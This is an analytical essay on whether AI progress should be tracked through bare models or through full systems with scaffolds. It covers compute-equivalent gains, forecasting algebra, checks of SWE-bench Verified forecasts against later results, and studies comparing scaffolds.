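Only the first reason concerns how high a system can score on a given test. Its numbers are hypothetical, although AlphaCode is a real case of the same method. The second and third concern abilities that many benchmarks don't test, such as answering from a private archive. Such a benchmark, if kept fixed, would not measure those improvements at all, whether it was run on bare models or on whole systems.

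The post also gives a real example of how the choice of measure can decide who is ahead. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% when each received five solved examples in the prompt. Google's launch announcement instead used a procedure that drew 32 reasoned answers from Gemini and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed, which raised its score to 90.04%. The comparison showed that Google had a better system than a single call to GPT-4, but it didn't show whether Google had a better model, because only Gemini was given 32 tries.

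The term caught on, and a survey by Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) describes researchers as "converging on a new systems paradigm" under that name. But the boundary between model and system has moved since 2024, because developers have trained some of the original components into the models. Much of the tool use that counted as the system's contribution in 2024 might now count as the model's.

### Compute-equivalent gain

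How much do improvements made after pretraining add? Davidson and colleagues surveyed published techniques to find out. They call them post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds, which overlap:

- Tools: teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a browser. For Toolformer, researchers fine-tuned a model of 6.7 billion parameters to use five tools.
- Prompting: changing the text that goes into the model, for example by adding solved examples or by asking for step-by-step reasoning, called chain of thought.
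- Scaffolding: programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. An agent called LATS explores a tree of possible actions, tries some and estimates which branches are worth pursuing.
- Solution choice: generating many answers and submitting one, picked by majority vote or by a second model, a verifier, that rates them.
- Data: making better material for fine-tuning. For Minerva, a mathematics model, researchers kept the notation that standard cleaning strips out of scientific papers.

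"Scaffold" can mean all the software around a model, including prompting and most of solution choice, but "scaffolding" here is a narrower category.

These techniques improve different benchmarks, and ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into training compute. Let f(C) be the score of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C and no enhancement. Add the technique, and the same model scores p*. Then find the larger amount of compute, C′, at which a model without the technique would score p*, so that f(C′) = p*. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is

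CEG = C′ / C.

A technique with a CEG of 5 on one test may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because more training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

Davidson and colleagues used only published results. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's as a lower bound on the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG). In one study of mathematical word problems, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one a verifier rated highest. It beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's CEG was more than 26.

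Where no such pair existed, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A later study improved the verifier by training it on human judgements of every step in a solution, where earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. The conversion goes like this:

1. With the old kind of verifier, the model scored 52%. A model pretrained with about 200 times the compute, also with the old kind of verifier, scored 72%. So 200 times the compute was worth 20 points.
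2. The new verifier raised the smaller model's score by about 8 points, which is 8/20, or 0.4, of that distance.
3. On a logarithmic scale, 0.4 of the way to a factor of 200 is 200^0.4, or about 8.

The new verifier therefore improved performance about as much as using eight times the training compute would have. Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. The table gives one example of each kind of technique, with the compute needed to set it up and to run it.

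| Kind | Example | CEG | One-time compute, as a share of training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, on short programming tasks | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verifier with 100 candidates | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
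| Data | Minerva | about 5 on science and technology; over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

The one-time compute needed was typically below 1% of the original training compute and sometimes below 0.01%, so Minerva was an exception. These figures leave out labour, which can be considerable. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 human labels, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

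The survey by Davidson and colleagues is strong evidence against tracking progress by pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against tracking the post-trained model, because it measured gains over a model fresh from pretraining, or close to it. Fine-tuning on better data changes the model's weights, so a series that follows post-trained models would also capture that improvement. One of the largest figures in the survey, a CEG above 3,900, is for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which developers now do to practically every model they release. Only the gains from prompting, scaffolding and solution choice clearly lie outside the post-trained model, and in the table these methods cost 10 to 200 times as much to run, except for the step-by-step verifier, which cost no more to run than the verifier it replaced.

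### How far to trust the estimates

The figures are also less reliable than they look. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest CEG they could calculate, and the researchers who invented a technique had usually chosen the benchmarks. Their figure for chain of thought relied on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, so the extra compute had improved its performance less than it should have. When they repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, chain of thought had a CEG between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless. The tasks were also less mathematical, so the two estimates are not directly comparable, but a fall from over 9 to 2 or less shows how much the figure depends on the models and tests.

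The ratio can also become enormous because training is a bad way to raise a particular score. In the hypothetical coding contest above, tripling the training budget gained 5 points and building a system gained 50. The same straight-line method would give a CEG of 3^(50/5), or about 59,000, for a system that only generates programs and tests them. Davidson and colleagues had the same problem with Minerva, where they estimated a CEG of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning and majority voting together on one mathematics benchmark. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. For many agent tasks they could give no estimate, because a bare model can't do the task at any size.

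Forecasters also can't safely multiply the gains together. Five techniques, each with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5, would then equal more than 3,000 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, but they found too few studies to check, and the results of those studies vary. Adding majority voting to Minerva's fine-tuning raised the estimated CEG from 5 to only 6 on a set of arithmetic word problems, but from 67 to 2,400 on problems from university courses. The AlphaCode team added six techniques to a small model one at a time and raised its solve rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, though three of the additions lowered the rate slightly.

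Davidson and colleagues reply that they have little confidence in any single estimate, but that many rough estimates together still indicate the usual size of the benefit. That is reasonable if some errors raise the estimates and others lower them. Several of the errors here raise them, so "more than 5" is better treated as evidence that cheap techniques can matter a good deal than as a typical value for a forecast.

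Forecasting a trend also requires knowing how fast the gains grow, which the survey doesn't show. A technique that gives a one-time gain raises the whole trend line without making it steeper. Davidson and colleagues think majority voting may be such a technique, while tool use and agent designs have room to improve. (Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts count similar gains under the name "unhobbling".) Davidson and colleagues also argue that larger models often benefit more, which would widen the gap between model and system over time. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, had difficulty learning to use their tools. But in the Anthropic data, the benefit of chain of thought did not noticeably grow between 52 and 175 billion parameters, except on the dataset where the estimate had failed.

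### Whether a score can belong to a model

A more direct argument against measuring by model is that an agent's score is not a property of its model. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Their leading example is Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores on SWE-bench Pro differed by 9.5 points between the SEAL scaffold and Claude Code. In SEAL, the six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so changing the scaffold around one model moved its score about twice as far as the gap between first and sixth place. The numbers come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor. Different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets, so the comparison can't show which part of Claude Code made the difference.

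The explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A heater on its own can't hold a room at 20 degrees, however powerful it is. A thermostat has to measure the temperature and switch the heater on and off. In their account the model is the heater, choosing an action from whatever is in its context, and the scaffold is the thermostat. They name three things that the scaffold controls:

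- stability, whether the run on average keeps getting closer to its goal
- context drift, how quickly information that matters to the task drops out of the context
- control lag, the number of steps between a failure that the scaffold detects and the moment the model receives a correction

Proponents of measuring the whole system argue that the scaffold will still matter as models improve. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake depends on the scaffold. They point out that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code rather than removing them.

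Recovery from errors depends on both the model and the scaffold. In the tests reported in *Finding the Right Fit*, models started nearly all the repairs of their own mistakes, but they needed the scaffold to report the failure clearly.

The claim is also narrower than the title suggests. Zhang and colleagues restrict it to long tasks and models of similar ability, and their controlled test, in which the scaffold mattered more than the model, used three models chosen for their similar ability. Those conditions fit a leaderboard on a given day, but a trend line joins models released years apart, which are not similar. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the SWE-agent scaffold raised the software repair score by 24 points, far more than the 9.5-point gap between SEAL and Claude Code. Over a few years, then, the model could account for most of the rise in scores even if the scaffold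 determines most of the rankings in any one month.

Zhang and colleagues agree that a deployed agent combines a model and a scaffold, and that its users rightly benefit from a better scaffold, but they insist that anyone comparing models must isolate the model's share. They ask evaluators to disclose the scaffold, and don't conclude that everyone should track the best system. Every agent score would come with a "harness card" describing the scaffold under seven headings, including its tools, context handling, retry rules and checks. Where possible, evaluators would also run at least two models in at least two scaffolds, and supporters of either measure could use the results.

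### What published evaluations leave out

Papers that test language models rarely report the full setup. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to sort 112,303 records of academic papers published since 2022, and kept 18,574 that test named language models on practical work such as medicine, law, teaching or programming. Of the papers that tested models capable of extended reasoning, 21.2% disclosed in the full text whether the reasoning was switched on. Of those that tested models capable of using tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers gave every setting that applied, yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

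For each paper in the audit, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the ECI score of the best model tested with that of the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap, the audit's main result, was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the median gap is about nine months of progress at that rate.

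The size of that gap is uncertain because fewer than one paper in five gives the date of testing. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing was done 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median was 3.52 points, or about three months. The gap stays positive under every assumption, but the 10.45 figure should be reported with this range.

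The ECI gap compares models with each other and doesn't measure scaffolds, so someone who prefers to measure models can accept all of this and recommend testing newer ones. The settings that the papers leave out are what support measuring whole systems. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at some diagnosis wants to know what a good system could do for a patient today, but most of these papers don't even report what kind of system failed.

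To illustrate how much might be missing, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades in turn, such as removing reasoning, removing tools and using a poorer scaffold, to reach 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates, and the other three use measured scores but also switch to an older model, so the exercise shows how losses could compound but doesn't measure them. They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the published conclusions would change.

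### The price of the best system

The best system at a given date often wins partly by using more compute on each task. Gemini's 90% on MMLU took 32 reasoned answers per question, and the verifier with 100 candidates used 200 times the compute of a single answer. In the AlphaCode work, a model of 300 million parameters that generated a million programs per problem beat a model of 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so generating more programs had a CEG above 100, although it only meant running the model more times. A system-level series can therefore rise because systems use more compute per task, without any new idea.

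Zaharia and colleagues answer that a high price is sometimes worth paying. Many people would pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion, but a single call to GPT-4 didn't let them spend more than a few cents. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between showing that something is possible and doing it at scale. Two hundred times the price of one answer is still far less than the cost of training a model, so it would hardly deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once. An insurer with a million claims would pay the extra cost a million times, so the record score may be irrelevant to it.

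An evaluator can deal with much of this by recording the best score any system reaches within a fixed cost per task. Cheaper ways of getting the same result then count as progress too. Zaharia and colleagues describe one example, FrugalGPT, a program that learns which model should handle each query. It matched the quality of the best single service while cutting the cost by up to 90%.

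## How the choice changes an extrapolation

Two forecasters who agree on every published score can still predict dates years apart for the same milestone if one extrapolates from the scores of models and the other from the scores of systems. The gap depends on how the scaffold's contribution changes over time.

### A model term and a scaffold term

Let M(t) be the ability, at time t, of the best model in a plain, fixed scaffold, and let S(t) be the ability of the best complete system. Ability has to be on a scale where ratios mean something, such as the time horizon. The scaffold's gain is the ratio G(t) = S(t) / M(t), and it includes whatever the system gets from extra tools and a bigger computing budget. In logarithms to base 2, where one unit is one doubling,

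log₂ S(t) = log₂ M(t) + log₂ G(t).

This equation is true by definition, so using it to forecast requires an assumption about how G will change. G can't drop below 1, because the plain scaffold is one of the systems included when finding the best score. The equation doesn't imply that models and scaffolds cause progress separately. The best system may run on a different model from the one that does best in the plain scaffold, or on several at once. Guo and colleagues describe scaffolds that assign planning, coding and checking to different models, and they use the model term for the whole set.

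Suppose the plain model's horizon is M₀ today and doubles every d months. It reaches a target T after

t = d · log₂(T / M₀) months.

If the scaffold multiplies the horizon by a constant G, the system gets there d · log₂ G months sooner, however distant the target is. If the gain itself doubles every g months, the two rates add up, and the system's doubling time D is given by

1/D = 1/d + 1/g.

If the system's gain over the model grows over time, the time it saves increases with the distance to the target. If the gain shrinks, the system's line rises more slowly than the model's until the two meet, because the rate of shrinkage offsets part of the model's progress.

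### A worked example

Suppose a plain model has a horizon of 12 hours, which doubles every 7 months. A target of 167 hours, about a working month, is 13.9 times that horizon, or 3.8 doublings away. These are round figures for illustration, not an estimate of the real trend.

| Scaffold's gain | Doubling time of the best system | Months until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 27 |
| Constant, 2x | 7 months | 20 |
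| Starts at 1x and doubles every year | 4.4 months | 17 |
| Starts at 2x and fades to nothing within a year | 16.8 months for a year, then 7 | 27 |

A scaffold that always doubles the model's horizon puts the system 7 months ahead of the model alone, because the model's horizon doubles every 7 months. The lead would be shorter if models improved faster. If the model's horizon doubled every 4 months, the same scaffold would put the system only 4 months ahead.

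The growing gain saves about 10 months, even though the scaffold is multiplying the horizon by only 2.6 when the system reaches 167 hours. The model alone would manage about 63 hours at that point. For a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the growing gain saves 19 months, while the constant gain still saves 7. The growth rate of the scaffold's gain therefore matters far more for distant targets than its present size.

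The last row covers the case where better models stop benefiting from the scaffold. The model's line keeps its slope, and the system's line flattens until the two meet. A forecaster who fitted a trend to system scores from that one year would find a doubling time of 16.8 months and expect the system to take 47 months to go from 24 hours to 167, when it would actually take 27.

The lines can also meet because developers train the scaffold's functions into the models. In that case the system's line keeps its slope and the model's line steepens. Suppose the best system starts with a horizon of 24 hours that doubles every 7 months, while plain models start at 12 hours and close the gap over two years. During those two years the plain models' horizon doubles every 5.4 months. If a forecaster extends both trends, plain models reach 2,000 hours after 40 months and the best system after 45. That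 is impossible, since a plain model can't beat the best system. The forecaster has wrongly assumed that plain models will keep improving at the faster rate after they catch up.

### Counting the scaffold twice

The slope of a trend fitted to systems already includes any improvement in the best scaffolds during the period covered by the data. A forecaster who then adds a term for better scaffolds counts that improvement twice.

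In the example, the best system doubles every 4.4 months when the scaffold's gain doubles yearly. A forecaster who sees only the system scores will fit 4.4 months. If they then add another yearly doubling because scaffolds are improving too, they get 3.2 months and expect 167 hours after 12 months instead of 17. They have in effect assumed that the scaffold's gain will double every six months. That might be right, but it would mean scaffolds improving twice as fast as before, which needs its own evidence. A forecaster can properly add to a system trend only the difference between the gain's future growth and its past growth, which may be zero or negative.

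An extrapolation can also count scaffold gains twice in its starting point. METR measures each model's time horizon in a scaffold it judged suitable for that model, so the horizon already includes part of a good scaffold's advantage over a bare one. Multiplying the horizon by the full advantage counts that part again.

A forecaster who fits a trend to models in a plain scaffold can add a separate term for gains from better scaffolds, but only for techniques that stay outside the model. A trend that includes o1, for instance, already reflects step-by-step reasoning, so adding a term for that technique would count its gains twice. If better scaffolds keep an advantage over the plain one, using the trend to forecast what AI will be able to do, with no scaffold term, puts every date too late.

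Many published series use a plain scaffold for some points and an elaborate one for others. This makes it hard to tell how much of the slope comes from scaffolds, or how much a forecaster could add to the trend for scaffold gains without counting them twice.

### A forecast of each kind

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used one method to make separate forecasts for plain and elaborate scaffolds. They chose it from six methods they had backtested. Each method predicted benchmark scores from either training compute or release date, and did so directly, through the first principal component, or through an Elo rating. The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. A model's rating rises more when it beats a strong opponent than a weak one.

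The backtest fitted each method to the oldest quarter of the 38 models and predicted the next quarter, then added that quarter to the data and predicted the one after it, and so on. Date through the principal component had the smallest typical error, at 8.2 percentage points. Date through Elo came second at 9.5, and compute through Elo came last at 19.7.

The real forecasts used the second-best method because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating. Many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component, and developers had mostly stopped publishing training compute. Some of the backtest's windows covered only two months, so its small errors are weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast eleven months ahead.

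The chosen method has two steps:

Elo = a · date + b

score = σ(k · Elo + c)

The first step is a line through the models that had the highest Elo when they came out. The second is the S-shaped curve again, fitted to all the models with results, and it is the only step that depends on the scaffold. For the "low-elicitation" forecast, Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curve to scores from their own simple scaffold. For software repair, they could use only the 14 of their 17 models that had an Elo rating. For the "high-elicitation" forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

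The inverse of σ turns a score p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale the second step is a straight line in Elo. Subtracting the low line from the high one gives

scaffold term = (k_high − k_low) · Elo + (c_high − c_low).

This is the same decomposition as before, with log-odds replacing the log horizon. The scaffold's advantage is constant if the two slopes are equal, and grows as models improve if k_high is larger. The high-elicitation forecast therefore needs no extra term for better scaffolds, but it assumes that scaffolds will keep adding as much at a given Elo as they did in the past.

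The data for the high-elicitation curve included both leaderboard entries and the team's own results with a simple scaffold. If the weaker models had mostly simple-scaffold results and the stronger ones mostly leaderboard results, the curve would be too steep, because part of the rise would come from better scaffolds rather than better models. Elo is also only a rough predictor of how well a model works as an agent. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had Elo ratings of 1285 and 1284, but with the simple scaffold they solved 20.6% and 33.1% of SWE-bench Verified.

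The forecasts cover SWE-bench Verified, Cybench's security-competition tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches human expert performance.

| Benchmark | January 2026, plain scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds | Later milestone | Date, plain scaffold | Date, best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
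| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 | December 2026 | no forecast |

(One summary in the paper rounds the first row differently, to 55% and 85%.) The 95% intervals are wide, running from October 2025 to September 2027 for 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffolds, and from August 2025 to May 2033 for expert level on RE-Bench.

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of measure changes the forecast date for reaching 90% by 22 months. Nearly all of that difference comes from a fixed head start for the best scaffolds, which lead by 1.74 in log-odds in January 2026. The plain forecast rises by 2.04 in log-odds over the two years it takes to go from 54% to 90%, or about 0.085 a month. At that pace, the lead equals 20 or 21 months of progress.

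On Cybench the forecasts are much closer, six months apart at 90%. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because far less work had gone into scaffolds for it. The measured gain from scaffolding therefore depends partly on how much effort people have put into building scaffolds, and a small gain may mean that nobody has yet built a good one for the task.

### How the forecasts turned out

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient place to check because the SWE-bench team scores both systems and models. On the full leaderboard, the team accepts anything from a simple agent loop to a system that makes several attempts and reviews them. On the Bash Only leaderboard, it runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, which provides a command line and a basic ReAct loop.

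The plain forecast was far too low. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent had scored 65%, already 11 points above the forecast for the following January. Simon Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) lists the results of a full run on that winter's models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, came first with 76.8%, almost 23 points above the forecast, and the tenth-place model still scored 70.0%. Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% in a separate run with the same scaffold, listed in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

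The forecast for the best scaffolds was about 6 points too high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a score of 80.9%, averaged over five trials. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still treated that score as the record in February 2026. The same month Sonar (2026), which sells code-checking software, claimed first place on the full leaderboard with 79.2%, also using Opus 4.5. A forum post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82%, which would still be 5 points below the forecast, but Anthropic lists that model at 77.2%.

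Other forecasters also overshot. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score at that point was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The dates for 90% give a similar picture. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had ten models above 90% in mini-SWE-agent, led by Claude Opus 5 with 97.0%, so the plain forecast of January 2028 was at least 16 months too late. The record was still 80.9% on 23 February 2026, so the first score above 90% must have come between those two dates. That makes March 2026 a good forecast for the best systems, off by six months at most. (A secondary tracker, Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, also lists Claude Mythos at 93.9%.)

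A different test is whether the scaffold's advantage was as large as forecast. The last column uses log-odds because percentages bunch together near 100, which makes them a poor way to compare gaps.

| | Plain scaffold | Best result | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 33% | 62.2% | 29 | 1.21 |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 33 | 1.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, winter of 2025–26 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4 | 0.25 |

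The scaffold's advantage was forecast to grow, but it shrank to about a seventh of the predicted size. Using 82% as the best result would make the gap 0.32, which changes little. About 70% of the shortfall arose because plain models did better than predicted, and the rest because the best systems did worse. This is roughly what we would expect if developers are training the scaffold's functions into their models.

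The RE-Bench forecast is harder to score. The outcome in Epoch AI's survey was 1.13 at the end of 2025, well above the forecast of 0.73. But the forecast was based on agents that METR had made little effort to improve, while the survey's figure may well be the best published result.

### Why the gap may look smaller than it is

The forecast and the results used different "plain" scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold stopped each run after 50 messages and deleted the oldest messages when the context filled up. Mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools but could still perform better. It began as 100 lines of Python, though Willison puts the version used in February 2026 at about 9,000 lines.

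Small choices in a simple scaffold can affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. The upgraded scaffold was still a simple loop.

Anthropic's own result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The model had reached 49.0% in a minimal scaffold with only a command line and a file editor, against 33% in the forecasters' scaffold. That is a difference of 0.67 in log-odds, and the plain forecast missed by 1.04. If mini-SWE-agent has a similar advantage over the forecasters' scaffold, nearly two thirds of the miss comes from comparing two different plain scaffolds. The earlier gap would also shrink, from 1.21 to 0.54, if measured from 49.0% to 62.2%. The fall to 0.25 would then be by about half, much less than the fall from 1.21.

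The benchmark also has faults that hide differences between scaffolds. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of these problems (59.4%). For instance, one problem asks for a change to a diagram tool, but its tests reject a correct solution unless a function has a particular name that the description never mentions.

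If some problems are nearly impossible, scores stop rising well below 100%, and a curve that levels off at 100% will overshoot. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, but Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors. Simply scaling the forecast of 87% to a ceiling of 90% or 95% gives 78% or 83%, on either side of the actual 80.9%. The overshoot may therefore be due more to the test than to scaffolds.

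A low ceiling on scores would also narrow the gap. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Measured against that ceiling, the gap in log-odds would be 1.49 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.5. The scaffold's advantage would still have shrunk, but by a third instead of four fifths. This is an extreme case, since models were solving some of the problems that look impossible, and OpenAI counts 31 that GPT-5.2 solved.

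The models may have managed this because their training data included the answers. The problems come from public code, and when OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models over 15 turns, all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem texts. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the comparison above, recalled the exact lines that one fix had changed and quoted a comment next to them word for word. A model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it in any scaffold, which again narrows the gap.

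By September 2026, memorization or very good guessing must account for much of the top scores. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 problems in the Vals AI run, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that the reviewers had found faulty. The plain forecast was clearly too low, but some of the apparent progress since then comes from benchmark problems leaking into training data.

Reasoning models also complicate the comparison. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before o1, and they warned that training models to reason could bring faster progress than they forecast. Ho and colleagues found that a similar September 2024 extrapolation of their capability scores would have slightly underestimated later progress, and they also point to reasoning models. If this is right, the plain models improved because of a new kind of training, whether or not it copied anything from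 scaffolds. The extra thinking time itself seems not to have mattered here for Opus 4.5, since Anthropic reports 80.6% with extended thinking and 80.9% without it.

Finally, software repair is only one kind of work, and developers have trained heavily for it. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on an internal set of hard search questions. The model scored 74.8% working alone and 92.3% when one copy divided up the work and other copies did the searching. That gap is 1.40 in log-odds, more than five times the model's gap on SWE-bench Verified. The test is Anthropic's own and the larger system presumably used much more computation, but the result is a good reason not to assume that scaffolds have stopped mattering everywhere.

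### What the disagreement depends on

Which of the two lines to use depends on three empirical facts that can't be derived from the algebra. The first is how large the scaffold's share is now. In the worked example, a 2x gain from the scaffold is worth seven months, and a 1.2x gain is worth less than two. If the true gain on most work is close to 1.2x, the choice between measuring models and measuring systems makes little difference to short-run forecasts.

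The slope of the extrapolation depends on whether the gain from scaffolding grows, stays the same or becomes something models can achieve without the scaffold, so this matters more for distant dates. Starace set out to test whether stronger models benefit less from a good scaffold. The SWE-bench Verified results fit that idea, but the search results show that a strong model can still gain a lot. If models do come to achieve the gain on their own, a forecaster also has to be careful with the model's own trend, since some of its speed may come from catching up, which can't continue.

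A scaffold can improve software repair at little extra cost. Sonar reports a cost of $1.26 per problem for its 79.2% score, against $1.05 for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent according to Vals AI. Other gains come from running a model many times on each task. If every doubling of the scaffold's gain took ten times as much computation per task, the system in the example that reaches 167 hours after 17 months would cost about 25 times as much to run on each task as it did at the start, not counting the extra length of the tasks. If users won't pay that much, the extrapolated line forecasts what somebody could demonstrate once rather than what people will use.

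## How much of a score comes from the scaffold

Several teams have run the same models in more than one scaffold to see how much the scores change. Some found almost no difference, while others found gaps of nearly 30 points for a single model. The studies compared different kinds of scaffold on different kinds of task, which explains much of the disagreement.

### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

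METR measures most time horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Skeptics have asked whether Claude Code and Codex would give longer horizons, since their developers have worked hard to tune them for software engineering. In February 2026 METR checked this by measuring Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

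Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent is also a loop, but it can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both have far more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. METR added messages about how many tokens were left and made the programs retry requests that timed out. It then read transcripts of tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse. In some cases METR's scoring code had rejected a correct answer because of a stray space or line break, so METR rescored those runs.

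METR used a bootstrap to check whether chance could explain the remaining differences. This method treats the observed results as a stand-in for all the results that could have occurred. A program draws a new set at random from the real results, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both horizons from the new set and repeats the procedure many times. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of these samples, which is about even. For GPT-5, Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%, which favors Triframe. By the usual standard, though, a difference is significant only if one scaffold has the longer horizon in about 97.5% of samples.

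These percentages show which scaffold is more likely to be ahead, but not by how much. METR concludes only that the choice "doesn't make a huge difference", so the difference could still be moderate.

METR checked whether the token limits had held the commercial scaffolds back by calculating what each agent would have scored under lower limits, counting any run that hadn't finished by the lower limit as a failure. If an agent's scores level off well before the real limit, more tokens would probably not help. Scores for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly leveled off, so METR reran that agent with 32 million tokens, four times the original limit, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

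METR had other reservations. OpenAI also offers GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may use Codex much better, though METR doubts it would more than double the horizon. METR also thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve both commercial scaffolds. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan in Claude Code, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

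The comparison was also harder on the commercial scaffolds because each had to beat the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model. Preliminary measurements suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The results are good evidence that a well-chosen general scaffold can match a commercial one on these tasks, but they don't show that every scaffold can.

### Estimates from the SWE-bench leaderboard

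Public leaderboards cover many more scaffolds, including bad ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran no models for *Coding Agents Have Converged*. They took the 134 SWE-bench Verified entries with a published result for every problem and tried to identify the model and scaffold each had used. Only 61 entries named a single usable model. These covered 55 of the more than one thousand possible pairings of their 34 scaffolds and 30 models.

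For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in nine, had a gap of 29.8 points. When Liu and colleagues instead held the scaffold fixed and changed the model, the median gap was 12 points.

These medians come from different sets of models and scaffolds, so the team also fitted a formula to estimate both effects together:

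score = average + scaffold effect + model effect

This works only for pairings that share models and scaffolds with one another, which left 20 pairings of ten scaffolds and seven models. The estimated effects spanned 37.6 points from the worst scaffold to the best, and 47.9 points from the worst model to the best. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two ranges are of the same order. They warn that the ranges are not shares of the variance and don't show what would happen if somebody swapped one scaffold for another. The teams that build good scaffolds may also have put more effort into everything else.

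The formula fits the scores almost perfectly (R² of 0.989), but it has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to match. Even random scores would give an R² of about 0.79 on average. A range also depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, and ten scaffolds give more chances of an unusually bad one than seven models do.

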